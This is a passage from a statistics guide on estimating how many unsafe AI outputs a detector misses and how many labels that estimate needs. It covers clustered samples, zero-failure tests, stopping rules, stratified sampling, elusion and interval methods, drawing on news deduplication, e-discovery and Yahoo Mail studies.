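The formula follows from the variance of an average. Each of the B outcomes in a cluster contributes its own variance, plus a covariance ρ times as large with each of the other B − 1 outcomes. Dividing the number of positives by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent positives that would carry as much information. The effective sample size replaces n in the Wilson formula, while the estimated recall stays the same.

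If, for example, B = 5 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2. The 59 pairs then carry about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the interval for recall widens to between 65% and 93%. The next table shows how much the result depends on the two assumptions.

| Matching pairs per story | ρ | Effective sample size | 95% interval for recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any number | 0 | 59 | 71.5% to 90.5% |
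| 5 | 0.1 | 42 | 69.1% to 91.5% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 27 | 65.0% to 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 16 | 58.9% to 94.4% |

Nobody has published ρ for these pairs, so none of the rows is the correct interval. The first row is very likely too narrow.

When clusters differ in size, Anglin follows the usual advice and replaces B with the average size. This works less well for pairs of articles because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of articles in a story. Suppose the 59 pairs came from five stories with five articles each and nine stories with two. The average is 4.2 pairs per story, which gives an effective sample size of 30 when ρ = 0.3. But most of the pairs come from the larger stories. If B is instead the cluster size averaged over pairs, which is 8.6, the effective sample size is only 18. The second calculation is exact when all pairs from the same story are equally correlated.

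### What happens without the correction

Anglin simulated the problem with a population of 2,000 people who had each written 60 texts. A classifier was right 90% of the time on average, but its success rate varied from person to person, which gave a ρ of about 0.1. Each simulated study sampled between 5 and 50 people and used either about three or about 30 texts from each.

With about 30 texts per person, the ordinary Agresti–Coull interval, which has good coverage for independent texts, contained the true value only about 65% of the time. Although ρ is only 0.1, clusters of this size produce a design effect of about 4.2, so the true standard error is about twice what the formula gives. The interval is therefore about half as wide as it should be, which reduces its coverage to about 66%.

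Using the effective sample size repairs most of this. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, it brought the coverage of the Agresti–Coull interval to 93.0%. A further correction allows for the small number of clusters, by multiplying the effective sample size by

$$\left(\frac{1.96}{t}\right)^2$$

where t is the corresponding value from Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are clusters. Coverage then reached 94.7%. In the illustration with five pairs per story, there would be about 12 stories, so t is 2.20. The effective sample size falls from 27 to 21, and the interval for recall becomes 62% to 94%.

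The Wald interval still had too little coverage after these corrections. Anglin recommends both corrections for Agresti–Coull and Wilson intervals when each person contributes many texts. An alternative, the hierarchical bootstrap, adds an imaginary person with one success and one failure, then resamples whole people, and then texts within each person. It also reached 94.7% coverage with 20 people. Resampling people but keeping all their texts reached only 91.7%, but its narrower intervals make it the better choice when each person contributes about three texts.

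Avoiding the clusters is even better. With 400 positives and a ρ of 0.1, Anglin calculates a margin of ±4.3 percentage points if each person contributes ten texts and ±9.3 points if each contributes 50.

Clustering in the population does not by itself make the uncorrected intervals unreliable. Anglin also drew 1,200 texts at random from the whole simulated population, without first choosing people, and the uncorrected intervals had coverage of about 95%. The problem in the news study comes from coding all the pairs among the same 252 articles. If the researcher had instead coded 20,705 pairs drawn at random from all the pairs in the corpus within the window, few matching pairs would have shared a story with another matching pair, and the uncorrected interval would have been about right for that corpus. The number of separate stories would still matter for estimating recall on next year's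 news.

### Labelling whole days of news

Another way to get more positives is to label everything from a period that is rich in them. Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022) did this for American newspapers in *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*. Local papers used to fill their front pages with agency reports, often shortened, and computer scans of the old pages add many spelling errors. The task is to find articles that come from the same original. This target is narrower than Nicholls and Bright's, because two separately written articles on the same event do not count as a match.

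Copies of a report appear within a few days, so labellers who read everything from one day can find nearly all of that day's copies. The test set of the resulting dataset, NEWS-COPY, covers every usable front-page article from two consecutive days in 1930 and one day in 1974. Its 14,211 articles contain 54,996 matching pairs, over 900 times as many as the British study found, even though only about 0.05% of pairs match, compared with 0.28% in the British study.

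A program first grouped articles that shared at least 1% of their five-word sequences. Student labellers split groups whose articles did not belong together and merged groups that did, then checked whether each article left on its own belonged to a group. Nobody went through all 101 million pairs, so the labour grows roughly with the number of articles rather than the number of pairs.

Because of this procedure, recall on NEWS-COPY covers only the copies that the filter or the students found. If two badly scanned copies share almost no five-word sequences and the students also fail to connect them, the dataset lists the pair as a non-match, and missing it does not lower a program's recall.

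The gap is probably small. A 1% threshold is very loose, given that known copies share 23% of their five-word sequences on average, and the students had another chance to find copies the filter missed when they checked single articles. Silcock and colleagues also examined 50 apparent false matches by one of their neural-network matchers, and only two were labelling mistakes. But the 23% is an average over copies that somebody found, and the matcher found all 50 of the false matches, so neither result can account for copies that the filter, the students and the matcher all missed.

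The 54,996 pairs are also heavily clustered, because they derive from 1,236 originals, or about 44 pairs for each. With ρ = 0.3, the effective sample size would be at most about 3,900, and the unequal group sizes would reduce it further. That is still enough to estimate recall for those three days to within a percentage point or two.

Results can be very different on other days. Silcock and colleagues' main measure is the adjusted Rand index rather than recall. It compares two groupings of the same articles, with 100 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. A simple matcher that counts shared word sequences scored 88.6 on the 1974 articles and 44.7 on those from 1930, where the scans are worse. Their best neural-network matcher scored 96.7 and 90.4. A team that labelled only the day in 1974 would have had a narrow interval for the simple matcher but would not have known how badly it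 does on papers from 1930.

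## How many outputs must be labelled under random sampling

A team can work out in advance how many outputs it must label. It first calculates how many positives it needs for an interval of the width it wants, then how many random outputs would contain that many positives.

### From the width of the interval to the number of labels

Let r be the recall the team expects and d the half-width of the interval it wants, so d = 0.05 means plus or minus five percentage points. With n positives, the Wald half-width is

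$$d=z\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Solving for n gives the positives needed, and dividing by the prevalence π gives the labels needed:

$$\text{positives needed}=\frac{z^2\,r(1-r)}{d^2} \qquad \text{labels needed}=\frac{\text{positives needed}}{\pi}$$

Marchant and Rubinstein express the same relationship as a variance. With N random labels, the variance of estimated recall is approximately r(1 − r)/(Nπ), where r is recall and π is the proportion of outputs that are positive. If positives are ten times rarer, the variance is ten times larger. The corresponding formula for accuracy does not include π.

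For an expected recall of 90% and a 95% confidence interval with a half-width of five percentage points, the labelled sample must contain 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 138, unsafe outputs.

| Prevalence | Labels needed for 138 positives |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 14,000 |
| 0.1% | 140,000 |
| 0.01% | 1.4 million |
| 0.001% | 14 million |

If the detector in the ten-million-output example missed 111 unsafe outputs, the prevalence is 0.011% and the plan takes about 1.2 million labels. At half a minute per label, one person would need roughly six years of full-time work. If it missed 9,000, about 138,000 labels are enough, because unsafe outputs are nine times as common and r(1 − r) is the same for a recall of 10% as for 90%. At a prevalence of 0.001%, the ten million outputs would contain only 100 unsafe ones, fewer than the formula requires. This happens because the formula assumes a pool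 much larger than the sample, and so ignores that labelling the whole pool would give its recall exactly.

Medical researchers plan trials of diagnostic tests in the same two steps, but their positives are usually much more common. In *Rapid PCR-based diagnosis of superficial mycoses with ROC-optimized cutoffs*, a study of a test for fungal infections, the researchers expected a recall of 85% and wanted to estimate it to within ten percentage points, which required 49 positives. Since 42.5% of earlier specimens had been positive, they needed 115 specimens. At a prevalence of 0.01%, finding 49 positives would require 490,000 labels.

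The planning formula is based on the Wald interval, so it underestimates the number of positives needed when recall is high and the sample is small. Anglin calculated the number needed for two better methods, the Agresti–Coull interval and a bootstrap that adds one imaginary catch and one imaginary miss to the sample.

| Expected recall | Half-width | Simple formula | Agresti–Coull | Adjusted bootstrap |
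| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 5 points | 246 | 245 | 243 |
| 90% | 2.5 points | 553 | 562 | 547 |
| 90% | 5 points | 138 | 145 | 138 |
| 90% | 10 points | 35 | 40 | 36 |
| 95% | 5 points | 73 | 93 | 78 |
| 95% | 10 points | 18 | 31 | 23 |

A Clopper–Pearson interval needs a few more positives, about 158 for a recall of 90% and a half-width of five points. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, a set of recommendations for evaluating blood tests, gives the same figure.

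The choice of method usually matters less than the team's guesses about recall and prevalence. If the true recall is 70% instead of 90%, 138 positives give a half-width of 7.6 points. If unsafe outputs are half as common as the team assumed, it will find about 69 positives and the half-width will be 7.1 points. Even if both guesses are right, the team has only about a 50% chance of finding at least 138 positives in 138,000 outputs at a prevalence of 0.1%. Labelling 158,000 outputs raises that chance to 95%.

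Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, tested how well language models detect benchmark faults, such as a leaked answer, in transcripts of AI agents at work. They aimed for 100 positives, enough to put the lower limit on recall at about 78% if the true recall was 85%. They calculated that this would mean screening about 1,000 transcripts at a prevalence of 10%, but they struggled to reach the target even after over-sampling flagged transcripts. For one kind of fault, broken tools, reviewers graded 167 transcripts and found ten positives. The recall interval for the better of the two models ran from 42% to 100%.

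### Showing only that recall exceeds a floor

A team needs fewer positives if it only wants to show that recall is above some floor. The simplest plan is to test n positives and pass the detector if it catches them all. The equation behind the rule of three, Rⁿ = 0.05, then gives the number needed for a floor of R:

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln R}$$

rounded up. For a floor of 90% the answer is 29, since 0.9²⁹ is 4.7% and 0.9²⁸ is 5.2%. If the plan tolerates up to f misses, n is the smallest number for which

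$$\sum_{i=0}^{f}\binom{n}{i}(1-R)^{i}R^{\,n-i}\le 0.05$$

Engineers have long used these plans. *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing* (Falk and Meeker, 2023) applies them to parts of artificial heart valves, where a miss corresponds to a fracture. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) uses the same numbers to decide how many computer simulations a nuclear safety analysis needs. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) gives the figures for an 80% floor in searches of legal documents.

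| Floor for recall | Positives, no misses | Positives, at most one miss | Positives, at most two misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

If 0.01% of outputs are unsafe, finding the 29 unsafe outputs needed for a 90% lower bound on the detector's recall requires labelling about 290,000 randomly sampled outputs. Finding the 299 needed for a 99% lower bound requires labelling about three million.

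Nicholls and Bright's news matcher was tested on 59 matching pairs. Catching all 59 would have established a lower limit of 95% on the share of matching pairs it catches. It missed ten, so the one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower limit is about 73%, and even that assumes the pairs are independent.

### A good detector can fail the test

These plans limit the risk of passing a bad detector to 5%, but they don't limit the risk of failing a good one. A detector's chance of passing, called the test's power, depends on how far its true recall is above the floor. Falk and Meeker calculate that a product with a true reliability of 99% has a 74.7% chance of passing the 29-item test for a 90% floor, and a 92.2% chance of passing the 46-item test, which allows one failure. The same calculation gives the chances for detectors closer to the floor.

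| True recall | 29 positives, no misses | 46 positives, at most one miss | 75 positives, at most three misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 91% | 6% | 7% | 9% |
| 95% | 23% | 32% | 48% |
| 97% | 41% | 60% | 81% |
| 99% | 75% | 92% | 99% |

A detector with 91% recall meets the requirement but will nearly always fail the test, so a failed test is weak evidence that recall is below the required minimum.

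Labelling a few more positives can lower a detector's chance of passing. With 29 to 45 positives, the detector must catch every one to pass a 90% recall floor. If its true recall is 95%, its chance of passing falls from 23% with 29 positives to 10% with 45, then rises to 32% with 46, where one miss is permitted. Lewis and colleagues found the same pattern for the 80% floor, where any number from 23 to 29 is a worse choice than 22. A team should therefore choose a sample size at which the plan first permits another miss.

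For larger samples, an approximate formula gives the number of positives needed. Let R₀ be the floor and R₁ the recall the team expects:

$$n=\left(\frac{z_{a}\sqrt{R_0(1-R_0)}+z_{b}\sqrt{R_1(1-R_1)}}{R_1-R_0}\right)^2$$

The first term in the numerator controls the risk of passing a detector whose recall is at the floor, and the second controls the risk of failing one with recall R₁. *The Validation of Deep Learning-Based Grading Model for Diabetic Retinopathy* used this formula to plan a trial of software that grades eye disease. The researchers expected a recall of 89% and needed 580 positives to show that it was above 85%. That sample size corresponds to z_a = 1.96 and z_b = 0.84, which gives software with 89% recall an 80% chance of passing.

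Narrow margins require many more positives because the margin between the true recall and the floor is in the denominator of the sample-size formula. A team would need about 5,400 positives to give a detector with 91% recall an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test for a 90% floor. If the true recall is 95%, about 180 are enough. Building a detector that clears the floor comfortably, or claiming a lower floor, is probably more sensible than trying to prove a one-point margin.

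### When to stop labelling

A team that doesn't know the prevalence can't predict how many labels will yield 29 positives, but it can label random outputs until it finds the 29th. The binomial formula still applies because the stopping point depends only on how many positives the labellers have found, not on whether the detector caught them. At a prevalence of 0.01%, this takes 290,000 labels on average, with a 95% range of roughly 195,000 to 405,000.

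Stopping as soon as the result looks good makes an inadequate detector more likely to pass. Suppose a team stops at 29 positives if the detector has missed none, at 46 if it has missed at most one, at 61 if at most two, and at 75 if at most three. Each of these tests alone would pass a detector with exactly 90% recall at most 5% of the time. Together they pass it about 10% of the time, because it has four chances to pass, and with unlimited further checks it would eventually pass.

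Stopping when the point estimate reaches the target has the same problem. Lewis and colleagues give an example from legal searches, in which reviewers work through a collection and stop once they have found half of a random sample of relevant documents. If the collection is large and the sample contains ten documents, the reviewers will on average have found only 45% of all the relevant documents when they stop, rather than half. Lewis and colleagues therefore fix in advance how many of the sampled documents the reviewers must find, with enough margin to guarantee the target recall.

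They also criticise a common practice in which reviewers sample the documents they have not read, resume the search if the sample contains any relevant ones, and repeat until a sample contains none. A safety team could easily do the same by sampling unflagged outputs, retraining its detector on any misses, and sampling again until it finds none. Each new sample gives a detector that still misses unsafe outputs another chance to pass by luck.

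A team can check its results before labelling is finished if it plans those checks in advance. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) proposes group sequential testing for model evaluations, which divides the permitted 5% error among the planned checks. The simplest division for four checks is 1.25% each. To show at the first check that a detector catches at least 90% of positives, the team would then need 42 positives with no misses, instead of 29.

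A team could also stop labelling when the interval is narrow enough, whatever the estimate is. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested this on evaluations of language models by replaying nine sets of results in 15 random orders each and stopping once the interval was 0.05 wide. All 135 replays stopped early, with a bias of about 0.01. The rule is riskier for recall near 100%, because a lucky run of catches also narrows the interval. With the Wald interval, the team would stop at once, because the width is zero until the first miss.

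Choosing the detector's threshold after seeing the positives raises a similar concern. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) proposes a no-miss test for software that estimates shoppers' ages. The paper sets the threshold afterwards, at the strictest value that still catches every under-age person in the sample, and warns that this could make the result optimistic. For a random sample of independent positives, though, the 95% guarantee still holds if the team commits to this rule beforehand. The resulting recall is below 90% only if all 29 positives score above the level that 90% of unsafe outputs reach, which again has probability 0.9²⁹. The guarantee no longer holds if the team tries several detectors or prompts on the same 29 positives and keeps one that catches them all.

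### Training a detector takes fewer positives than measuring it

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, a workshop paper by Tyagi and Heimersheim at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2025, examines whether a team with very few confirmed cases of misbehaviour can still train a useful probe. The handful of examples in the title is for training, so the title does not contradict the numbers above, though it may seem to. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to recognise spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9b, and dishonest answers from those of Llama-3.3-70B. Some training sets had equal numbers of positives and negatives, while others combined the same few positives with 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for dishonesty.

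With one to ten positives, the extra negatives raised the five best probes' area under the ROC curve by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty, and their recall at a 1% false positive rate by 9.3 and 3.4 percentage points. With 50 to 150 positives, the area barely increased, and recall rose by 1.5 and 4.1 points. The benefit did not clearly carry over to a different kind of spam, text messages, where the probes trained with extra negatives had recall 3.1 points lower with one to ten positives and 5.9 points lower with 50 to 150.

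Tyagi and Heimersheim trained their probes on the handful of positives mentioned in their paper's title, but tested every probe on a separate set, half of which was positive. They could do this because spam and dishonest answers are easy to collect for an experiment. A team with only three confirmed cases of real misbehaviour has no such test set. If it kept all three for testing and the probe caught them all, the one-sided 95% lower limit on recall would be 37%. With ten out of ten, it would be 74%.

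Training can work with so few positives because negatives also help locate the boundary between the classes, but measuring how many positives a detector misses requires positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o-mini write new spam emails modelled on the real ones, and doubling the number of positives this way improved training about as much as doubling the real ones. Increasing the number ten- or twentyfold made the probes worse, apparently because they learned the style of the generated emails. Neither extra negatives nor synthetic positives narrow the interval for recall on real traffic. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the positives and tests on the rest, lets a team use each positive for both training and testing, but ten positives still give only ten test results.

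## Sampling the flagged and unflagged outputs separately

A simple random sample doesn't use the number of outputs the detector flagged, which the team already knows. In the ten-million-output example, a random sample of 10,000 outputs would include about two of the 2,000 flagged ones, although one person could read all 2,000 in two or three days. A team can instead sample the flagged and unflagged pools separately, at any rate it chooses for each, and use their known sizes to combine the results.

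### Scaling up each count

Suppose the flagged pool holds N₁ outputs and the unflagged pool holds N₀. The team labels n₁ random outputs from the flagged pool and finds r₁ unsafe ones, then labels n₀ random outputs from the unflagged pool and finds r₀. It scales each count up to the size of its pool:

$$R_1=N_1\frac{r_1}{n_1} \qquad R_0=N_0\frac{r_0}{n_0} \qquad \text{recall}=\frac{R_1}{R_1+R_0}$$

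Here R₁ and R₀ are the estimated numbers of unsafe outputs in the two pools, so R₀ is the estimated number of misses.

In the running example, reviewers read all 2,000 flagged outputs, so R₁ is exactly 1,000. If they also label 100,000 random unflagged outputs and find nine unsafe, each of the nine represents about 100 unsafe outputs in the unflagged pool. R₀ is then about 900, and the estimated recall is 53%. Without this scaling, recall would wrongly appear to be 99%, because the detector flagged 1,000 of the 1,009 unsafe outputs that reviewers found.

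Estimating the number of misses is harder when the unflagged sample contains no unsafe outputs. By the rule of three, if none of 3,000 labelled outputs is unsafe, the detector could still have missed up to about 10,000. The table gives the one-sided 95% limits for larger samples.

| Unflagged outputs labelled, none unsafe | Misses still possible | Recall is at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 10,000 | 9% |
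| 10,000 | 3,000 | 25% |
| 30,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 300 | 77% |
| 270,000 | 111 | 90% |

A single unsafe output among the 270,000 would lower the last limit to 85%.

Sampling the pools separately hardly reduces the cost of showing that a good detector is good. At a prevalence of 0.01%, showing 90% recall with no misses in the sample takes about 290,000 labels if the team samples all outputs together, compared with 272,000 for the two pools. The saving is much larger for a bad detector. If the team reads every flagged output, the variance of its recall estimate is approximately

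$$\frac{\text{recall}^2\,(1-\text{recall})}{n_0\,\pi}$$

where π is the prevalence. This is the variance under simple random sampling multiplied by the recall. For a margin of five percentage points, a detector that missed 111 unsafe outputs still needs about 1.1 million labels instead of 1.2 million. One that missed 9,000 needs about 14,000 instead of 138,000.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, proved that even a cleverer scheme needs a minimum number of labels. Suppose a team wants to rule out m or more misses with at most a 5% risk of a false claim, and wants the check to succeed almost every time if there are no misses. It must then label at least 0.95 × N₀/m unflagged outputs on average. The proof compares a pool with no unsafe outputs to one with m of them in random places. A team that labels too few outputs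 will usually find nothing unsafe in either pool, so it cannot tell them apart.

To show 90% recall in the running example, the team has to rule out 112 or more misses. This takes at least 85,000 labels on unflagged outputs, even if the team uses earlier labels to choose each output. Plain random sampling of the unflagged pool takes about 264,000 labels after correcting for the pool's finite size, so a better sampling method could save at most about two thirds of them. The 85,000 minimum applies to guarantees that hold wherever the misses are. A team willing to assume, for instance, that most misses have fairly high detector scores may need fewer labels.

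### Low elusion is not high recall

Lawyers face the same problem in e-discovery, the search of a large collection for documents that a party must hand over in a lawsuit. They often sample the documents that the search left behind and calculate the share that are relevant after all, which they call elusion:

$$\text{elusion}=\frac{FN}{FN+TN}$$

When unsafe outputs are rare, elusion can be low even if the detector misses most of them. In the ten-million-output example, a detector that missed 111 unsafe outputs would have an elusion of 0.001% and a recall of 90%, while one that missed 9,000 would have an elusion of 0.09% and a recall of 10%. A detector that flagged nothing would have a recall of zero, but its elusion would equal the prevalence, which is at most 0.1% here.

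Recall depends on how elusion compares with prevalence:

$$\text{recall}=1-\frac{N_0}{N}\cdot\frac{\text{elusion}}{\pi}$$

where N is the total number of outputs. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the example of a collection in which 1% of items are relevant. An audit shows that missed relevant items make up at most 0.5% of the collection, which sounds reassuring, but the search could still have missed half of everything relevant. An elusion figure therefore needs a second number beside it, either the prevalence or the number of positives in the flagged pool.

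Common sample sizes can also mislead. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, criticise vendors who describe a sample of 385 documents as having a margin of error of ±5%, or one of 2,400 as having ±2%. Those margins apply to a share of all the sampled documents, such as the share that are relevant. If 3% of documents are relevant, a random sample of 2,400 contains about 72 relevant ones, so a recall of 75% has a margin of about ten points. Grossman and Cormack conclude that such samples may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success. Such samples provide even weaker evidence about recall when unsafe outputs are rare. If a team labels 2,400 unflagged outputs in the running example and finds none unsafe, it can claim a recall of only 7%.

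The unflagged pool also has to include everything that any earlier step discarded. Legal teams often select documents by keyword, run a classifier on those documents, and have people review the ones it selects. Grossman and Cormack point out that if these steps have recalls of 70%, 80% and 75%, the whole process finds only 42% of the relevant documents, yet vendors often measure only the classifier's recall. A safety team could make the same mistake if it filters outputs before sending them to a language-model judge, because the judge's recall on the outputs it receives leaves out every unsafe output that the filter dropped.

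### Webber's interval for recall

The recall estimate from two samples tends to be too high. Webber illustrates this with a flagged pool like the one in the running example, with 2,000 documents, 1,000 of them relevant. The unflagged pool has 100,000 documents, 3,000 of them relevant, so the true recall is 25%. Reviewers label 100 documents from each pool. The estimate averages 31% over all the samples they might draw.

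The bias arises because undercounting the misses raises estimated recall more than overcounting them by the same number lowers it. The unflagged sample contains three relevant documents on average, and each stands for 1,000. If it contains five, the estimated recall falls to about 17%, which is eight points too low. If it contains one, the estimate rises to about 50%, which is 25 points too high. About one sample in twenty contains none, which gives an estimate of 100%. In the ten-million-output example, a team that labels 3,000 unflagged outputs has a 7% chance of finding no misses, and so estimating recall at 100%, even if the detector missed 9,000 and its true recall is 10%.

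The simplest interval, the "naive binomial", treats all the labelled positives as one binomial sample. Suppose reviewers find 1,000 unsafe outputs in the flagged pool and nine among 100,000 unflagged outputs. This method puts recall between 50% and 56%, treating all 1,009 positives as equally informative even though nearly all the uncertainty comes from the nine unflagged ones.

A better approximation calculates the variance of R₁ and R₀ separately and combines them:

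$$\text{Var(recall)}\approx\frac{R_0^2\,\text{Var}(R_1)+R_1^2\,\text{Var}(R_0)}{(R_1+R_0)^4}$$

It then adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives an interval of 36% to 69% in the example. But like the Wald interval, this normal-approximation interval shrinks to a single point at 100% when the sample contains no misses.

Webber recommends a Bayesian simulation, the beta-binomial method:

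1. For each pool, draw a plausible share of positives from the distribution Beta(r + ½, n − r + ½), where n is the number of items labelled and r the number of positives found.
2. Use that share to draw the number of positives among the pool's unlabelled items from a binomial distribution, and add the r positives already found.
3. Compute recall from the totals for the two pools.
4. Repeat this 40,000 times, sort the results, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

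If the unflagged sample contains no positives, the upper limit becomes 100%, and if the flagged sample contains none, the lower limit becomes zero. The halves come from the prior used in the Jeffreys interval. If reviewers have read the whole flagged pool, R₁ is fixed rather than drawn.

The method gives a recall interval of 38% to 69% when nine of 100,000 unflagged outputs are unsafe, and 11% to 100% when none of 3,000 are.

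Webber tested nine methods on simulated searches, drawing 1,000 samples from each of 1,000 simulated cases per scenario. In a "neutral" scenario, between 2% and 80% of documents were relevant. A "legal" scenario imitated e-discovery, with collections of 500,000 to 50 million documents of which 0.3% to 11.5% were relevant. The table gives results for five of these methods, all at a nominal 95% confidence level.

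| Method | Coverage, neutral | Coverage, legal | Average width, legal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive binomial | 90% | 70% | 13 points |
| Normal approximation | 94% | 86% | 23 points |
| Normal, adding one positive and one negative per pool | 95% | 90% | 27 points |
| Normal, adding two of each | 95% | 83% | 24 points |
| Beta-binomial | 95% | 95% | 28 points |

The Agresti–Coull adjustment adds two imaginary positives and two imaginary negatives to a sample, and it works well for a single proportion. It made coverage worse in the legal scenario because scaling up the unflagged sample also scales up the imaginary positives. If a team has labelled 3,000 of the 9,998,000 unflagged outputs, adding two imaginary unsafe ones adds about 6,700 imaginary misses to the estimate.

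The normal approximation is one of the weaker methods, but in many individual cases its coverage was closer to 95% than the beta-binomial method's. In other cases its coverage was far too low. Webber notes that an evaluator cannot tell from the sample which kind of case it is, so the method that is reliable overall is the safer choice.

Even the rarest positives in these simulations were almost 30 times as common as in a ten-million-output pool with 111 misses. The beta-binomial method is also designed for 95% coverage on average, so its coverage can be lower in particular cases. If the detector missed 9,000 unsafe outputs and the team labels 3,000 unflagged ones, an exact calculation gives coverage of about 91%. In most of the failures, the sample contains no misses and the interval starts at 10.7%, just above the true recall of 10%.

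Webber also recalculated the official results of the legal search task at the 2009 Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards institute NIST. The organisers had grouped the documents in each collection by which teams had retrieved them, and had sampled sparsely from the large group that no team retrieved. For one team with an estimated recall of 77.8%, the normal approximation gives an interval from 48.5% to 107.0%, even though the team had missed several documents known to be relevant and so its recall had to be below 100%. The beta-binomial interval is 45.1% to 92.8%.

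On another topic, the same team estimated recall at 86.5%. The normal interval runs from 83.2% to 89.7%, which seems to put recall above 80%, but the beta-binomial interval runs from 62.3% to 88.1%, with the estimate near its upper end. This lopsidedness is typical when the sample from a huge unflagged pool contains few or no positives, because there may be far more misses than estimated but there cannot be many fewer.

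### A guaranteed lower limit

Webber's method is for two-sided intervals with good average coverage, and it left guaranteed one-sided limits to later work. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari supply them. Their method takes a lower limit L₁ for the number of positives in the flagged pool and an upper limit U₀ for the number in the unflagged pool, both of the Clopper–Pearson type or its equivalent for finite pools. Then

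$$\text{recall}\ge\frac{L_1}{L_1+U_0}$$

If each limit has a 2.5% risk of error, the claim about recall holds with at least 95% confidence.

In one worked example, a search flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Reviewers label 300 unflagged sentences and find none relevant, so the search missed at most 853 relevant sentences. They label 500 flagged sentences and find 100 relevant, so at least 4,983 of the flagged sentences are relevant. Recall is therefore at least 4,983/5,836, or 85.3% after rounding down. This lower limit would have been 79% if the unflagged sample had contained one relevant sentence, and 75% if it had contained two.

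In the running example, the team has read every flagged output, so it knows R₁ exactly and can assign the whole 5% risk to the limit for the unflagged outputs. The figures in the first table above are limits of this kind.

A team can use the same approach to choose a threshold if it lists the candidates and sets a maximum acceptable number of misses in advance. The team starts with the threshold that flags the most outputs and tests whether the number of misses is below the maximum. It then tests thresholds that flag fewer and fewer outputs, stops at the first failure, and keeps the last threshold that passed. Each test can use the full 5% risk because a threshold that flags fewer outputs never has fewer misses. The team can therefore end up with an unacceptable threshold only if the first unacceptable one it tests passes by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time.

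This kind of guarantee holds only if the team fixed the detector, or the list of thresholds, before looking at the labels. Misses found in the audit are useful for retraining, but the retrained detector needs a fresh sample.

### How to divide the labels

Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023), in *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, worked out how many labels each pool should get. They were monitoring classifiers at Yahoo Mail that sort messages into categories such as travel or invoices, some of which make up less than 1% of mail. People had to label a new sample every few weeks, and the company wanted both precision and recall estimated to within five percentage points.

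Their interval starts from the share of positives in each pool, p₁ for flagged items and p₀ for unflagged ones. With k = N₁/N₀, recall depends only on the ratio of these shares:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1}{k}\cdot\dfrac{p_0}{p_1}}$$

The logarithm of p₀/p₁ is closer to normally distributed than recall itself, and its variance is approximately

$$\frac{1-p_1}{n_1p_1}+\frac{1-p_0}{n_0p_0}$$

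The method computes an interval for the logarithm and converts its endpoints to recall values. The resulting interval is always between 0% and 100% and can be lopsided. When reviewers find nine misses among 100,000 unflagged outputs and know the flagged pool exactly, the interval is 37% to 68%, close to the beta-binomial result.

In simulations by Shang and colleagues, the method's coverage for recall was between 93.6% and 96.1%, but the unflagged sample contained about ten or more misses on average in every setting they tried. They advise having counts of at least five or ten in all four cells of the confusion matrix. With no misses in the sample, the formula fails because zero has no logarithm. If the detector in the running example missed 111 unsafe outputs, a team would have to label about 900,000 unflagged outputs to expect ten misses. For smaller samples, the beta-binomial method or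 the guaranteed limit is a better choice.

The variance formula also gives the best division of a fixed number of labels:

$$\frac{n_1}{n_0}=\sqrt{\frac{p_0/(1-p_0)}{p_1/(1-p_1)}}$$

The pool where positives are rarer gets more labels, because its count has the larger relative error.

For one Yahoo Mail classifier, a random sample of 5,000 messages contained 138 true positives, 22 false positives, 108 misses and 4,732 true negatives. Precision was 86.3%, with a margin of error of 5.3 percentage points, and recall was 56.1%, with a margin of 6.2 points. The formula assigns about 6% of labels to flagged messages, compared with 3% in the random sample. Shang and colleagues calculate that labelling 265 flagged and 4,340 unflagged messages, 4,605 in total, would reduce both margins to five points. Simple random sampling would need about 7,700 messages to reach the same margin on recall.

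Most of that saving comes from using the known pool sizes, and very little from the exact split. If the team had kept the original 5,000 messages but calculated recall by scaling up the sample results from each pool to the pool's full size, the margin would have been about 4.8 points instead of 6.2. The best split of 5,000 labels gives almost the same margin as this.

In the ten-million-output example, half of the flagged outputs are unsafe. If the detector missed 111 unsafe outputs, the formula assigns one label to the flagged pool for every 300 in the unflagged pool. If it missed 9,000, the formula assigns one for every 33. Either way, nearly all the labels go to the unflagged pool.

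Webber recommends putting 20% of the labels in the flagged pool and 80% in the unflagged pool, based on simulated collections of five million documents, of which a search had retrieved 500,000. If recall and precision are both 50% in such a collection, the formula of Shang and colleagues also gives almost exactly 20:80. The running example needs a different split because its unflagged pool contains so few positives. If its flagged pool were large enough to take a fifth of the labels and the detector missed 111 unsafe outputs, using 20:80 instead would widen the interval by only about 11%.

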